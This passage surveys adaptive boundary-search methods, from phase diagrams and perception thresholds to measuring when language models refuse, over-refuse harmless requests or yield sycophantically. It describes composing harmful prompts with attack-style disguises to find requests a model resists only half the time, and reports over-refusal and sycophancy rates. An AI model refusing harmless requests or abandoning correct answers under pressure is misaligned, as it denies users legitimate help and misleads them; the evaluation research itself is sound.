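Here d is the distance from an experiment to the boundary, negative if the experiment is on the wrong side, and ε is 0.015 on axes that run from −3 to 3. The penalty is almost zero for an experiment well inside the correct region and grows steadily with distance on the wrong side. In tests on two magnets, removing the tool made little difference to average accuracy, because the measure depends on area and a ragged edge hardly affects it. The tool did make the diagram coherent, with connected boundaries.

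Phasonaut's most serious weakness is that it rarely abandons its first idea. The second agent seldom questions the phases it receives, even when new results contradict them. There is no automatic way to detect such an error, because the true phase diagram of a new system is unknown. Amelung and colleagues suggest that people compare repeated runs, or ask the agent for predictions and test them.

### When the savings hold

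All of these searches had few axes. Even the four-element alloy had only two, because Fan and colleagues kept nickel and titanium in equal amounts. *Active Learning for Discovering Complex Phase Diagrams with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) needed 37 of 441 grid points to bring the error of a magnet's phase diagram below 5% with two axes, and about 99 of 1,210 with three. Both are about 8% of the grid. At that share, a search over six axes with 11 points each would take more than 140,000 tests. Fan and colleagues also warn that standard Gaussian processes become hard to use with many axes.

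The phases in most of these materials form connected regions, so a few tests inside a region reveal a lot about the rest of it. Zhu and colleagues state this connectedness as an assumption, and CAMEO builds it into its map. Dai and colleagues' method doesn't require it, and Fan and colleagues' searches found separate pockets in an alloy. A search can easily miss a pocket that is smaller than the gaps between its tests, and Zhu and colleagues showed that the choice of method can make this worse. A rival method tested only along known boundaries and never searched elsewhere for undiscovered phases. Their own method found all four phases of a test diagram and mapped them perfectly after 83 tests. A language model might refuse a few scattered phrasings of a question and answer all the others, which would be more like the alloy's pockets than a single connected region.

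CAMEO and AMASE also needed fewer measurements because their measurements were repeatable. One diffraction pattern was enough to identify the phases in a sample, whereas one answer from a language model gives almost no information about how often a behavior occurs. At 40 answers per setting, 37 settings would take 1,480 answers. If a grid also needs 40 answers per setting, the ratio between the two methods stays the same, but both need many more measurements. Unlike a tin–bismuth film, which wears out with heating, a language model doesn't wear out with testing, so an experimenter can return to any setting.

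Known physical laws helped most in AMASE, which used a few measured boundaries to determine free energies and then used those energies to predict the rest of the phase diagram. CAMEO's theoretical phase diagram shows the risk of relying on a law that fits only approximately. No one has comparable formulas for predicting when an AI model will refuse, so a search for refusal boundaries has to rely mainly on the weaker assumption that similar settings produce similar behavior.

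## Two tests of the search rules: noisy answers and abrupt jumps

Language models lack the repeatable measurements that helped the materials scientists, and their behavior may jump between neighboring settings. Two studies from outside AI each tested search rules on one of these problems. Letham and colleagues looked for the limits of human perception, where each trial gives only a yes or a no. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) looked for boundaries in computer simulations whose output changes abruptly.

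### From yes-or-no answers to a map

A detection threshold is the weakest stimulus that a person can perceive. Asking people whether they saw something is unreliable, because they differ in how sure they want to be before they say yes. Experimenters might instead show an image with a faint pattern and ask which half contains random noise. A person who sees nothing has to guess and is right half the time, so the rate of correct answers runs from 50% to 100%, and experimenters usually set the threshold at 75%. The weakest visible contrast depends on the image's brightness, size and other properties, so the thresholds together form a boundary.

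Letham and colleagues turn the hidden score s into a rate p with an S-shaped curve, p = Φ(s), called the probit model. Here Φ(s) is the probability that a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below s. Scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2 give rates of 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%, and a rate of 75%, the threshold, corresponds to a score of γ = 0.674.

If the surrogate's best guess for the score is μ and its uncertainty is σ, the probability that a setting lies below the threshold, called the level-set posterior, is

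Φ((γ − μ)/σ)

At a setting with μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.5, the best guess is a rate of 88%, well above the 75% threshold, but the uncertainty is large. The formula gives Φ(−1.05), a 14.7% probability that the true rate is below the threshold. Calculating this probability at every setting produces a map that shows both the boundary and where the boundary is uncertain.

One more trial at this setting would change the map only a little. A correct answer would lower the probability from 14.7% to 11.3%, and a mistake would raise it to 35.3%. Letham and colleagues derived exact formulas for these updates at the tested setting and every other one, so software can calculate in advance how each possible answer would change the map. Choosing the next test this way usually took less than a second, which is fast enough for an experiment with a person waiting.

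### Local and global rules

A look-ahead rule works out the consequences of a test before running it, as CAMEO's risk minimization does. When the answers are yes or no, the rule weights the map that would follow from each answer by the probability of that answer. A local rule counts only the improvement at the tested setting, while a global rule adds up the improvement at many settings, here 500 spread evenly over the whole space.

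The rules also need a measure of improvement. One option is the expected number of misclassified settings, but useful tests can score poorly on it. In the example above, the map classifies the setting as above the threshold, with a 14.7% chance of being wrong. A correct answer would lower that chance to 11.3%, and an incorrect one would raise it to 35.3%. Both are below 50%, so the classification would stay the same either way. Under the surrogate, the probability of a correct answer is 0.858, so the average chance of error after the test is 0.858 × 11.3% + 0.142 × 35.3% = 14.7%, the same as before. A local rule that uses this measure therefore gives the test a score of zero.

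Entropy avoids this problem. It measures how uncertain the map's classification of a setting is, from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for a 50–50 split. In the example, the test lowers entropy from 0.60 bits to an average of 0.57, so it counts as somewhat useful even though it can't change the classification yet. Letham and colleagues also introduced a global rule that favors tests likely to change the estimated size of the region below the threshold.

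### From two axes to eight

Letham and colleagues compared eight strategies on artificial problems with two, six and eight axes, averaging over 280 runs. Every strategy used the same surrogate and started from 10 quasi-random tests. The researchers scored each map by the average squared gap between its probabilities and the truth.

With two axes, all the boundary-seeking rules beat quasi-random sampling, and the straddle rule was among the best. With six axes, the straddle rule was no better than quasi-random sampling, and the local entropy rule was much worse. With eight axes, the straddle rule and both local rules did substantially worse than quasi-random sampling. The global entropy rule and the size-based rule did best with both six and eight axes.

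The straddle and local rules failed mainly because they put too many tests at the edges of the space. On the six-axis problem, 99% of the local entropy rule's samples lay near an edge, meaning within 5% of either end of the range on at least one axis. The global entropy rule placed 80% of its samples near an edge, the size-based rule 55%, and quasi-random sampling 47%. Even coverage should also give 47%, because the middle 90% of each axis is away from its ends and 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

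A Gaussian process is most uncertain at the edges of the search space because it has data on only one side of them. A test there reveals a lot about the edge, which is all that a local rule measures, but little about the interior. If each test returned a precise number, one test would remove most of the uncertainty at that point, and the rule would then select points elsewhere. A single yes or no leaves most of the uncertainty in place, so the edges keep getting the highest scores. A space with eight axes also has 256 corners to test, compared with four for a square.

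Starting with more quasi-random tests helps the local entropy rule. When Letham and colleagues made the first 250 of the 750 tests quasi-random on the six-axis problem, the rule did slightly better than quasi-random sampling alone. It still did worse than the global rules, which performed about equally well with 10 or 250 initial tests.

Adjusting the straddle rule's weight on uncertainty is a less reliable remedy. Letham and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which none of several ways to set it worked consistently well. The randomized version by Inatsu and colleagues needs no tuning, and they proved that its average classification loss shrinks toward zero. However, they assumed that the noise follows the same bell curve at every setting, which isn't true of yes-or-no answers.

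Letham and colleagues next tested the rules on contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint patterns. One of the researchers judged 1,000 images that varied in eight properties, including brightness, contrast, size and position. The team fitted a surrogate to the answers using six of the properties, treated that surrogate as the truth and simulated new answers from it. In 280 runs, the straddle rule and the local rules again did no better than quasi-random sampling, and the global rules did best. This test was somewhat easier than a real experiment, because the simulated truth came from the same kind of Gaussian process that the searches used.

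### Why even coverage is hard to beat

Quasi-random sampling did so well partly because single answers are noisy. The standard error of one answer is 0.50 at p = 0.5, 0.43 at p = 0.75 and 0.14 at p = 0.98. It shrinks as p approaches 1 because more of the answers agree. In the perception tasks, the rate can vary only between 0.5 and 1, so the noise at the threshold is nearly as large as the whole range.

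The boundary is still a good place to test because the rate there responds more strongly to the hidden score. Estimating the score with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 39 answers at a rate of 50%, compared with about 190 at 98%. But a rule that targets the boundary from the start relies on a surrogate built from a few nearly uninformative answers, so its estimate of the boundary may be far off.

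The shape of the target also matters. An optimum is often a single setting, so an optimizer can ignore most of the space once it has found the right area. A boundary in a space with eight axes is a seven-dimensional surface. If each axis has ten steps, a flat boundary at right angles to one axis passes through 10 million cells, compared with 10 in a space with two axes. A search can't test that many, so it has to infer most of the boundary from widely spread tests. Quasi-random sampling spreads tests this way without a surrogate.

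Spreading tests out according to the surrogate's uncertainty does not have the same effect. Two rules that reduce uncertainty everywhere, without regard to the threshold, did significantly worse than quasi-random sampling on the larger problems. Letham and colleagues note that much earlier research on boundary searches left out a random or quasi-random baseline, and recommend always including one. Without it, an experimenter varying eight features of a prompt could easily use the straddle rule without noticing that a fixed design would have given a better map.

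### Entering known rates

An experimenter sometimes knows the rate at a few settings before the search begins. In *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used such knowledge to study how far a virtual-reality headset's cameras can be from the wearer's eyes, and how much delay they can add, before the wearer notices. The rate of correct answers must be 50% with no offset, because the two images that the wearer compares are identical, and close to 100% with the largest offsets.

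Wu and colleagues gave the surrogate these rates as approximate measurements. For instance, a known 50% rate became a range of 42% to 58%. With both the global entropy rule and the size-based rule, this produced more accurate boundaries than adding made-up answers at the same settings. Searches with no prior knowledge did much worse. Very strict constraints didn't necessarily help, because the surrogate then adapted slowly to new answers.

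The rates for a language model are rarely known in advance, but an experimenter can measure one or two of them well, such as the rate without any pressure. The surrogate could then treat any measured rate as known while the search uses its remaining answers elsewhere.

### How a smooth surrogate blurs a jump

Betti and colleagues studied simulations that always give the same output for the same inputs, but whose output can change abruptly when an input changes slightly. In one, a ball rolls over a landscape with two valleys and bounces off a wall at either end. The inputs are the launch speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls. The ball comes to rest in one of the valleys, at 1 or 2 meters, and the threshold is the peak between them, at 1.5 meters. No setting gives an output of exactly 1.5, so a search for settings where the output equals the threshold cannot find any.

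A small example shows what a Gaussian process does with such a jump. Suppose the output is 0 up to step 50 and 1 beyond it, and the experimenter has tested steps 45 and 55. With a starting guess of 0.5 and a length l of 10 steps, the surrogate makes these predictions:

| Step | True output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 53 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 55 | 1 | 1 |
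| 60 | 1 | 1.21 |

The predicted curve rises gradually and then overshoots, because a smooth curve that is climbing at step 55 can't level off immediately. It crosses 0.1 at about step 46 and 0.9 at about step 54, although the true output passes both values in the same jump. The software can fit the jump more tightly with a shorter l, but each test then provides less information about its neighbors everywhere, including far from the jump, where the output is constant.

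Some surrogates allow for jumps. In two-dimensional examples, the model in *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions* (2021) predicted better near the edges of regions than an ordinary Gaussian process fitted to nearby data. Betti and colleagues argue that locating only the boundary takes less data than reconstructing an output that jumps.

### Classification with a support vector machine

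Betti and colleagues replace each output with a label, +1 if it reaches the threshold and −1 if it doesn't, and search only for the boundary between the labels. AMASE similarly classified samples by whether they contained bismuth crystals. In the step example, the labels are the same for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the choice of threshold within that range no longer affects the estimated boundary.

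Their classifier is a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between itself and the nearest tests on either side. It computes

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢe^(−c·dᵢ²) + b

where yᵢ is the label of test i, dᵢ is its distance from the setting x, and c controls how quickly its influence fades. Fitting determines the weights αᵢ and the offset b. The sign of g gives the predicted regime, and the estimated boundary is where g = 0. Most tests far from the boundary get a weight of zero, so g and its slope are quick to calculate.

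An obvious way to choose the next test is to pick the candidate with g closest to 0. But this often produces a cluster of tests on one stretch of the boundary and leaves other stretches unexplored, much as Bryan and colleagues found when they always tested the most doubtful setting. Betti and colleagues' method spreads its tests along the boundary in four steps:

1. It treats (β/2)g² as the height of a landscape, with β = 50. The estimated boundary forms the floor of a valley.
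2. It simulates particles moving through this landscape, a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The slope pushes a particle back toward the valley floor but hardly affects its motion along the valley, so its momentum carries it along the boundary.
3. From about 2,000 points that the particles visit, it selects 5 or 10 that are far from each other and from earlier tests.
4. It runs the real simulation at these settings, labels the results and fits the classifier again.

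### How much the method saved

Betti and colleagues report how accurate each method became within a fixed budget, so their results can't be summarized as a single saving like CAMEO's factor of ten. They measure accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect map. The score combines the fraction of a method's assignments to a regime that are correct with the fraction of the regime's settings that the method finds.

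On the rolling ball, with three axes and 250 tests, the classification methods reached 0.97. The straddle rule did well at first but never reached that level. The gap was wider for a simulated genetic switch in bacteria, where either of two proteins ends up dominant. With four axes and the same budget, the Gaussian process methods did not reach 0.95 in any run, and only the new method reached 0.99 in more than a negligible share of runs. In a simulated dam break with four axes and 200 tests, the Gaussian process methods again did poorly, and the new method used its tests most efficiently.

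Most of these gains came from switching to classification. On the rolling ball problem, moving along the boundary gave little advantage over a simpler classification method that also spread out its tests. The advantage grew as axes were added and boundaries became more winding. Betti and colleagues gave the Gaussian processes a kernel suited to rougher functions, which makes the comparison fairer, but they did not include a Gaussian process classifier. *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces* (2018) used one with adaptively chosen tests on heart simulations whose output jumps. The results favor classification over predicting the output, but they don't show that a support vector machine is the best classifier.

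Spreading tests evenly, without regard to the boundary, was a strong competitor here too. On the two more winding of three artificial curves, choosing the candidates closest to the estimated boundary missed whole stretches of the true one. The largest distance between the estimated and true boundaries was greater with this approach than with even spreading. On the most winding curve, even spreading was the best strategy early on. Betti and colleagues suggest a larger initial sample when an experimenter expects a complicated boundary.

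The method has no obvious way to find a separate piece of boundary that the initial sample missed, because its particles follow the boundary already found. If a language model's refusals form scattered pockets, the search might trace the edge of one pocket very accurately and never find the others.

The method also assumes noise-free output, and Betti and colleagues leave noisy simulations to future work. If a language model shows a behavior 20% of the time on one side of a boundary and 80% on the other, labeling each of 250 settings from a single answer would get about 50 labels wrong. A support vector machine can tolerate some wrong labels, but a few close together could create a false boundary, and the search would then use tests to trace it. Labeling each setting by the majority of 11 answers would reduce the expected number of wrong labels to about three, but it would require 2,750 answers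 instead of 250.

### When answers are random and the switch is sharp

On a single axis, a tipping point is easier to find from noisy answers when the rate jumps there than when it changes gradually. With a gradual change, settings near the tipping point have rates close to 50%, so it takes many answers to tell which side they are on. If the rate jumps, even the nearest settings have rates clearly above or below 50%. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) calls noise with such a jump "more benign".

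Gretta and Price cite a formula for the average number of answers that a search needs when the rate jumps from ½ − ε to ½ + ε somewhere among n positions:

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε))) / C

Here δ is the accepted chance of a wrong result, and C is the most information, in bits, that one answer can provide. C equals 1 − H, where H is the entropy of an answer with probability ½ − ε. For 100 positions and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives:

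| Rate before the switch | Rate after the switch | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 27 |
| 20% | 80% | 47 |
| 40% | 60% | 398 |

The earlier 100-step grid took 4,000 answers. With rates of 20% and 80%, doubling the number of positions adds fewer than four answers. With rates of 40% and 60%, it takes more than eight times as many. The formula assumes that the experimenter knows ε and that the two rates are equally far from 50%.

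For a gradual change, the number of answers needed to locate the tipping point depends on how steeply the rate crosses 50%. Ramdas and Singh (2015), in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, consider rates whose distance from 50% grows as the (k−1)th power of the distance from the tipping point. The best achievable error in locating that point shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2k−2)), where T is the number of answers. If the rate crosses 50% in a straight line, k is 2, and halving the error takes about four times as many answers. If the curve flattens at the crossing, with k = 3, halving the error takes about sixteen times as many.

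Random answers can also put a floor or a ceiling on the rate. A model might show a behavior 5% of the time under no pressure and only 80% under the strongest pressure. Perception researchers face the same problem with people who guess or lose concentration. They often use a curve with four unknowns: the threshold, the slope, the guess rate, which sets the floor, and the lapse rate, which sets the ceiling.

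The best tests depend on which of these unknowns the experimenter wants to learn. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to choose tests for whichever unknowns the user specifies. To estimate the threshold and slope, the network tested near the estimated threshold, but to estimate the guess and lapse rates, it chose very easy stimuli at the extremes, where a mistake is probably due to chance. A standard method that tried to estimate all four unknowns at once was less accurate on the guess and lapse rates, because it chose tests mostly to learn the threshold and slope.

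In a search for a language model's tipping point, a few tests at the mildest and strongest pressure are therefore worth running. If the rate levels off at 45%, a search for the 50% point will fail no matter how many answers it uses. An experimenter who knows the lowest and highest rates can choose a threshold between them.

With several axes, a probit surrogate and a global rule can handle random answers, but the surrogate will still blur a jump. The blur is milder if the model answers randomly on both sides of the jump. A jump from 20% to 80% raises the hidden score by 1.7, from −0.84 to 0.84, while a jump from 1% to 99% raises it by 4.7. If the two rates are equally far from 50%, the blur has little effect on the estimated 50% boundary, because the smooth curve passes through the middle of the jump. The estimated 30% and 70% boundaries would fall on opposite sides of the jump, even though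 the true rate crosses both thresholds at the same place. A gap between those two estimates is therefore weak evidence that the model changes gradually, unless tests inside the gap show intermediate rates.

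## Prompts: finding the requests on which a model is evenly split

The searches so far moved along axes that an experimenter could set, such as temperature or the speed of a ball. The wording of a prompt has no such axis. A researcher can rewrite a question in thousands of ways, and no rule determines which version lies halfway between two others. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, therefore look for individual prompts that a model handles well about half the time, instead of mapping the boundary. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, uses these prompts to place the model on a scale.

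The method covers four behaviors: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look suspicious (failing to do so is over-refusal), following instructions with constraints, and keeping to a correct answer under pressure from the user (failing to do so is sycophancy). A pass means the model showed the desired behavior, so the pass rate is the behavior rate.

An ordinary benchmark contains few prompts on which a given model is evenly split. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the 1,000 hostile conversations in one collection. Most answers to such a benchmark do little to distinguish the models.

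### One scale for prompts and models

Wang and colleagues use the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for scoring tests of people. It gives each model m an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty β, and predicts the pass rate from the difference:

p = σ(θ − β), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The difference θ − β is the log-odds of a pass. For example, Wang and colleagues place phi-4 at 1.35 on the sycophancy scale and Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 3.13. On a prompt of difficulty 1.35, phi-4 should pass 50% of the time and Phi-4-reasoning-plus σ(1.78) = 86% of the time. The weakest model they used to build the scale, at −2.44, should pass 2% of the time.

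Prompts that a model passes about half the time give the most precise estimate of its ability θ. This is because, as in the perception experiments, the rate changes most with the hidden score (here θ) when it is near 50%. The information in one answer is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Forty answers to an evenly split prompt therefore give an estimate of θ with a standard error of 0.32. The same precision would take about 25 times as many answers at a pass rate of 0.99.

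To build the scale, Wang and colleagues chose nine reference models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families. For each behavior, they composed 500 prompts at random and planned to collect 40 answers from each model to each prompt, or 180,000 answers per behavior. They stopped a prompt after 14 answers per model if every model had either passed all 14 or failed all 14. This reduced the number of answers by 33.5% for instruction following but only 3.5% for sycophancy, where few prompts met that condition.

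They then kept the prompts on which at least one model had a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, which left 183 to 416 prompts per behavior. They fitted all the abilities and difficulties together on these prompts. A score of 0 is the average of the nine models.

The models' positions on this scale are fairly stable. When Wang and colleagues removed one reference model and refitted, the removed model's position moved by at most 0.08. The difficulties of individual prompts were less stable. They typically moved about three times as far as chance would produce if the Rasch model were exactly right, and a few moved by more than 10 units.

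### Searching for evenly split prompts

The random prompts may include few that split a particular model evenly, so Wang and colleagues wrote a search that composes new prompts for that model. Each prompt combines a plain request with up to three modifications that make it harder to handle well. For harmful requests, the modifications are disguises and framings from published work on attacks. For harmless requests, which test over-refusal, they are features that make the request look dangerous, such as urgency or alarming vocabulary. With 1,500 harmless requests and 52 modifications, there are about 33 million combinations of one request and three modifications, which is too many to test.

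One round of the search goes as follows.

1. **Pick a request.** The search keeps a record of how well each request has done, in the form of a probability distribution. It draws a random number from every distribution and takes the request with the highest draw, a technique called Thompson sampling. Requests that did well tend to win, but untried ones still get a chance.
2. **Pick how many modifications to add,** from zero to three. At the start, zero is by far the most likely.
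3. **Pick the modifications,** again by Thompson sampling, leaving out combinations that don't fit together.
4. **Compose the prompt.** Another language model, the composer, rewrites the request to include the modifications.
5. **Estimate the pass rate p̂.** The model under test answers 14 times. If between 30% and 70% of these answers pass, it answers 26 more times.
6. **Update.** The search computes a reward, 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|, and adjusts its records.

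The reward is 1 at p̂ = 0.5, 0.4 at p̂ = 0.8 and 0 at p̂ = 1. A prompt rejected after 14 answers also gets 0, so a prompt with a final p̂ of 0.8 gets 0.4 only if its first 14 answers were more evenly split than that.

Suppose the search picks the question of how to sharpen a kitchen knife, one of Wang and colleagues' examples for over-refusal, and the model answers the plain question all 14 times. The reward is 0, and the search shifts some weight from zero modifications to one. In a later round it picks the same question with two modifications (alarming keywords and technical jargon), and the composer writes a request for a "lethal edge" with "maximum cutting penetration". The model answers helpfully 8 times out of 14 and then 22 times out of 40, so p̂ = 0.55 and the reward is 0.9. The search saves the prompt, credits the question with 0.9 and each modification with half of that, and becomes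 more likely to use two modifications again.

For most behaviors, the search saves a prompt if p̂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It stops after finding 50 such prompts, after 1,000 rounds, or after 200 rounds without a new one. There are more harmless requests than rounds, so the search can't try them all, and it learns mostly about the modifications and how many to add.

This search is adaptive, but it learns only which ingredients have worked. Unlike the level-set searches in earlier sections, it does not measure how close prompts are to each other or predict the result for a specific untested prompt.

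### How close the prompts came to 50%

Wang and colleagues ran the search on each of the nine reference models and then gave every prompt it found to all nine. They calculated each prompt's difficulty from the answers, then used the Rasch model to predict the pass rate of the reference model the prompt was made for. If the scale works, the predicted pass rate should be about 0.5, and stronger models should have received harder prompts. A rank correlation between model strength and prompt difficulty measures the latter, with 1 meaning that the two orders agree perfectly.

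| Behavior | Rank correlation | Average predicted pass rate, lowest and highest of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.47–0.83 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.92 | 0.48–0.61 |
| Following instructions | 0.97 | 0.35–0.56 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 0.97 | 0.39–0.54 |

The correlations could be slightly inflated, because a model's own answers help determine the difficulty of its prompts. With those answers excluded, the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.97.

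The 0.83 is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on harmful requests. Mistral-Nemo-12B also missed, with 0.71. The search worked, since it saved only prompts that the model being tested had passed about half the time. The error comes from the scale, because a single number for ability can't describe a model that fails on prompts that are easy for most others. The other models handled the DeepSeek model's prompts so well that the fit placed those prompts about 1.6 units below that model's ability.

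Wang and colleagues did not compare the search with random composition at the same budget, the kind of baseline that Letham and colleagues recommend, so we don't know how much the search saves.

### Placing a new model

Once each prompt has been assigned a difficulty, a new model can take a short test using computerized adaptive testing, a procedure also used in exams for people. The model first answers five prompts of varied difficulty, 40 times each. The software estimates θ from these answers, picks the unused prompt whose difficulty is closest to that estimate, collects 40 more answers and updates the estimate. It repeats this until the estimate settles or the model has answered about 50 prompts. The test therefore takes at most about 2,000 answers, compared with 16,640 for all 416 sycophancy prompts.

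Wang and colleagues tested this on five models from families outside the reference group, giving 20 combinations of model and behavior. In the 13 combinations where the model's ability lay within the range of the nine reference models, the short test's results differed from those of the full set of prompts by 0.13 to 0.24 on average, depending on the behavior. A difference of 0.24 changes a predicted rate near 50% by about six percentage points.

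In the other seven combinations, the model lay outside the range, where there are few suitable prompts. The average gap was 0.74 for harmful requests, 0.38 for over-refusal, 0.09 for instruction following and 0.71 for sycophancy. To fix this, the method runs the search on the new model, has the reference models answer the resulting prompts to determine their difficulty, and adds those prompts to the test. Wang and colleagues did this for six of the seven. The table shows how far apart the short test and the full set were before and after the additions.

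| Model | Behavior | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | Refusing harmful requests | 1.31 | 0.16 |
| phi-4 | Refusing harmful requests | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Refusing harmful requests | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | Answering harmless requests | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | Following instructions | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Resisting sycophancy | 1.35 | 0.61 |

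The new prompts usually helped. The last row shows a weakness in the trigger for the search. The software starts searching only if the short test puts the model more than 0.5 outside the reference range, which for sycophancy ends at 2.18. The short test put Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 1.78, inside the range, while the full set put it at 3.13. In such a case the test would end with a wrong score and no warning. Even after the new prompts, the short test's stated standard error was 0.04, far less than the remaining gap of 0.61. The calculation of that error assumes the Rasch model and the difficulties are correct, so it leaves out the main sources of error.

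Other researchers use adaptive testing to choose prompts from existing benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues cut the number of prompts by at least 80% on every benchmark where a shorter test could reproduce the full ranking of models with a correlation above 0.90. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues needed only about ten prompts on several benchmarks, 97–99% fewer than the full set. These reductions exclude calibration, for which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected nearly a million answers from up to 192 models.

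Both groups let prompts differ in how sharply they separate models, using p = σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the difficulty and a the sharpness. The information in an answer is then a²p(1 − p). A prompt with a = 2 and a pass rate of 0.9 provides 0.36, more than the 0.25 from an evenly split prompt with a = 1, so the best next prompt isn't always the one with a pass rate closest to 50%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the Rasch model's assumption of equal sharpness failed on all eight of their benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that allowing unequal sharpness predicted unseen results worse than the Rasch model for all four behaviors. Their nine reference models are probably too few to estimate a separate sharpness for every prompt.

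A rate of 50% also means something different in the two kinds of study. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per prompt with randomness turned off, so their 50% reflects uncertainty about an answer that is more or less fixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same model given the same prompt sometimes answers one way and sometimes the other.

### Refusing more, or telling harm apart better

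Of the five new models, Falcon-H1R-7B had the highest score for refusing harmful requests (3.60) and the lowest for answering harmless ones (−2.20). A model that refuses more requests of every kind would show this pattern. The pattern is common: across 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests.

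Signal detection theory separates a general readiness to refuse from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless requests refused, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

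Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. The quantity d′ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and c is the refusal threshold, with a lower c meaning more refusals. The formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones.

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used these formulas on models that accept images as well as text. They sent the models 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests, with and without a plain white image attached. None of the requests mentioned an image.

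| Model | Input | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | Text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | With blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Text only | 90.1% | 40.0% | 1.53 | −0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | With blank image | 96.8% | 74.1% | 1.19 | −1.25 |

In the first row, z(0.618) = 0.30 and z(0.209) = −0.81, so d′ is 1.11 and c is about 0.25. The image hardly changed LLaVA's d′, but it made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often. A developer who tested only harmful requests would wrongly conclude that the image had made LLaVA worse at recognizing harm. With the image, Qwen instead refused far more harmless requests and became worse at telling them apart from harmful ones.

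Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models, five of them with reasoning both off and on, for 22 configurations. The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 configurations, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7. It clearly changed d′ in 11, lowering it in 8 and raising it in 3. Photographs mostly had about the same effect as the blank image. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 configurations where the researchers could test this.

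The image often came after the request. These models read from left to right, so a later image can't change how they process the words of the request. Yet the threshold still moved in 14 of 19 such configurations, so the image must act at a later step, closer to the decision to refuse.

System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, also act mainly on the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) compared eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models. The average threshold c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering. At a d′ of 2.4, a typical value in their data, switching from the answering prompts to the refusal prompts raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. Adding explicit rules and a default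 for doubtful cases lowered c further but did not reliably change d′.

Both studies compared a fixed set of conditions and used no adaptive design. Their results still matter for a search because a request that splits a model evenly under one system prompt may not do so under another, or with an image attached. A list of evenly split prompts is therefore valid only for the conditions under which the search was run.

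The threshold c is a kind of tipping point on an axis of evidence that nobody can observe directly. For decisions about when to act, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) scores the evidence in each question and plots a model's rate of yes answers against that score. The point where the curve crosses 50% corresponds to c, and its slope corresponds to d′. If researchers could score the harmfulness of requests in the same way, an adaptive search could measure the position and steepness of a refusal boundary.

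### Errors from the judge and the composer

All of these rates depend on a judge. Equal error rates in both directions leave a true rate of 50% unchanged, as the first section showed, but a judge's errors are often unequal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula. If r is the true pass rate, s the share of true passes that the judge labels correctly and t the share of true failures that it labels correctly, then

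judged rate = r·s + (1 − r)(1 − t)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that marks 10% of passes as failures and 30% of failures as passes. With this judge, a true pass rate of 50% appears as 60%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for recovering the true rate, r = (judged rate + t − 1)/(s + t − 1), where s is the share of passes the judge labels correctly and t is the share of failures it labels correctly. For the same judge, a judged rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 33%, so a search for prompts with a judged rate of 50% would collect prompts that the model fails two times out of three.

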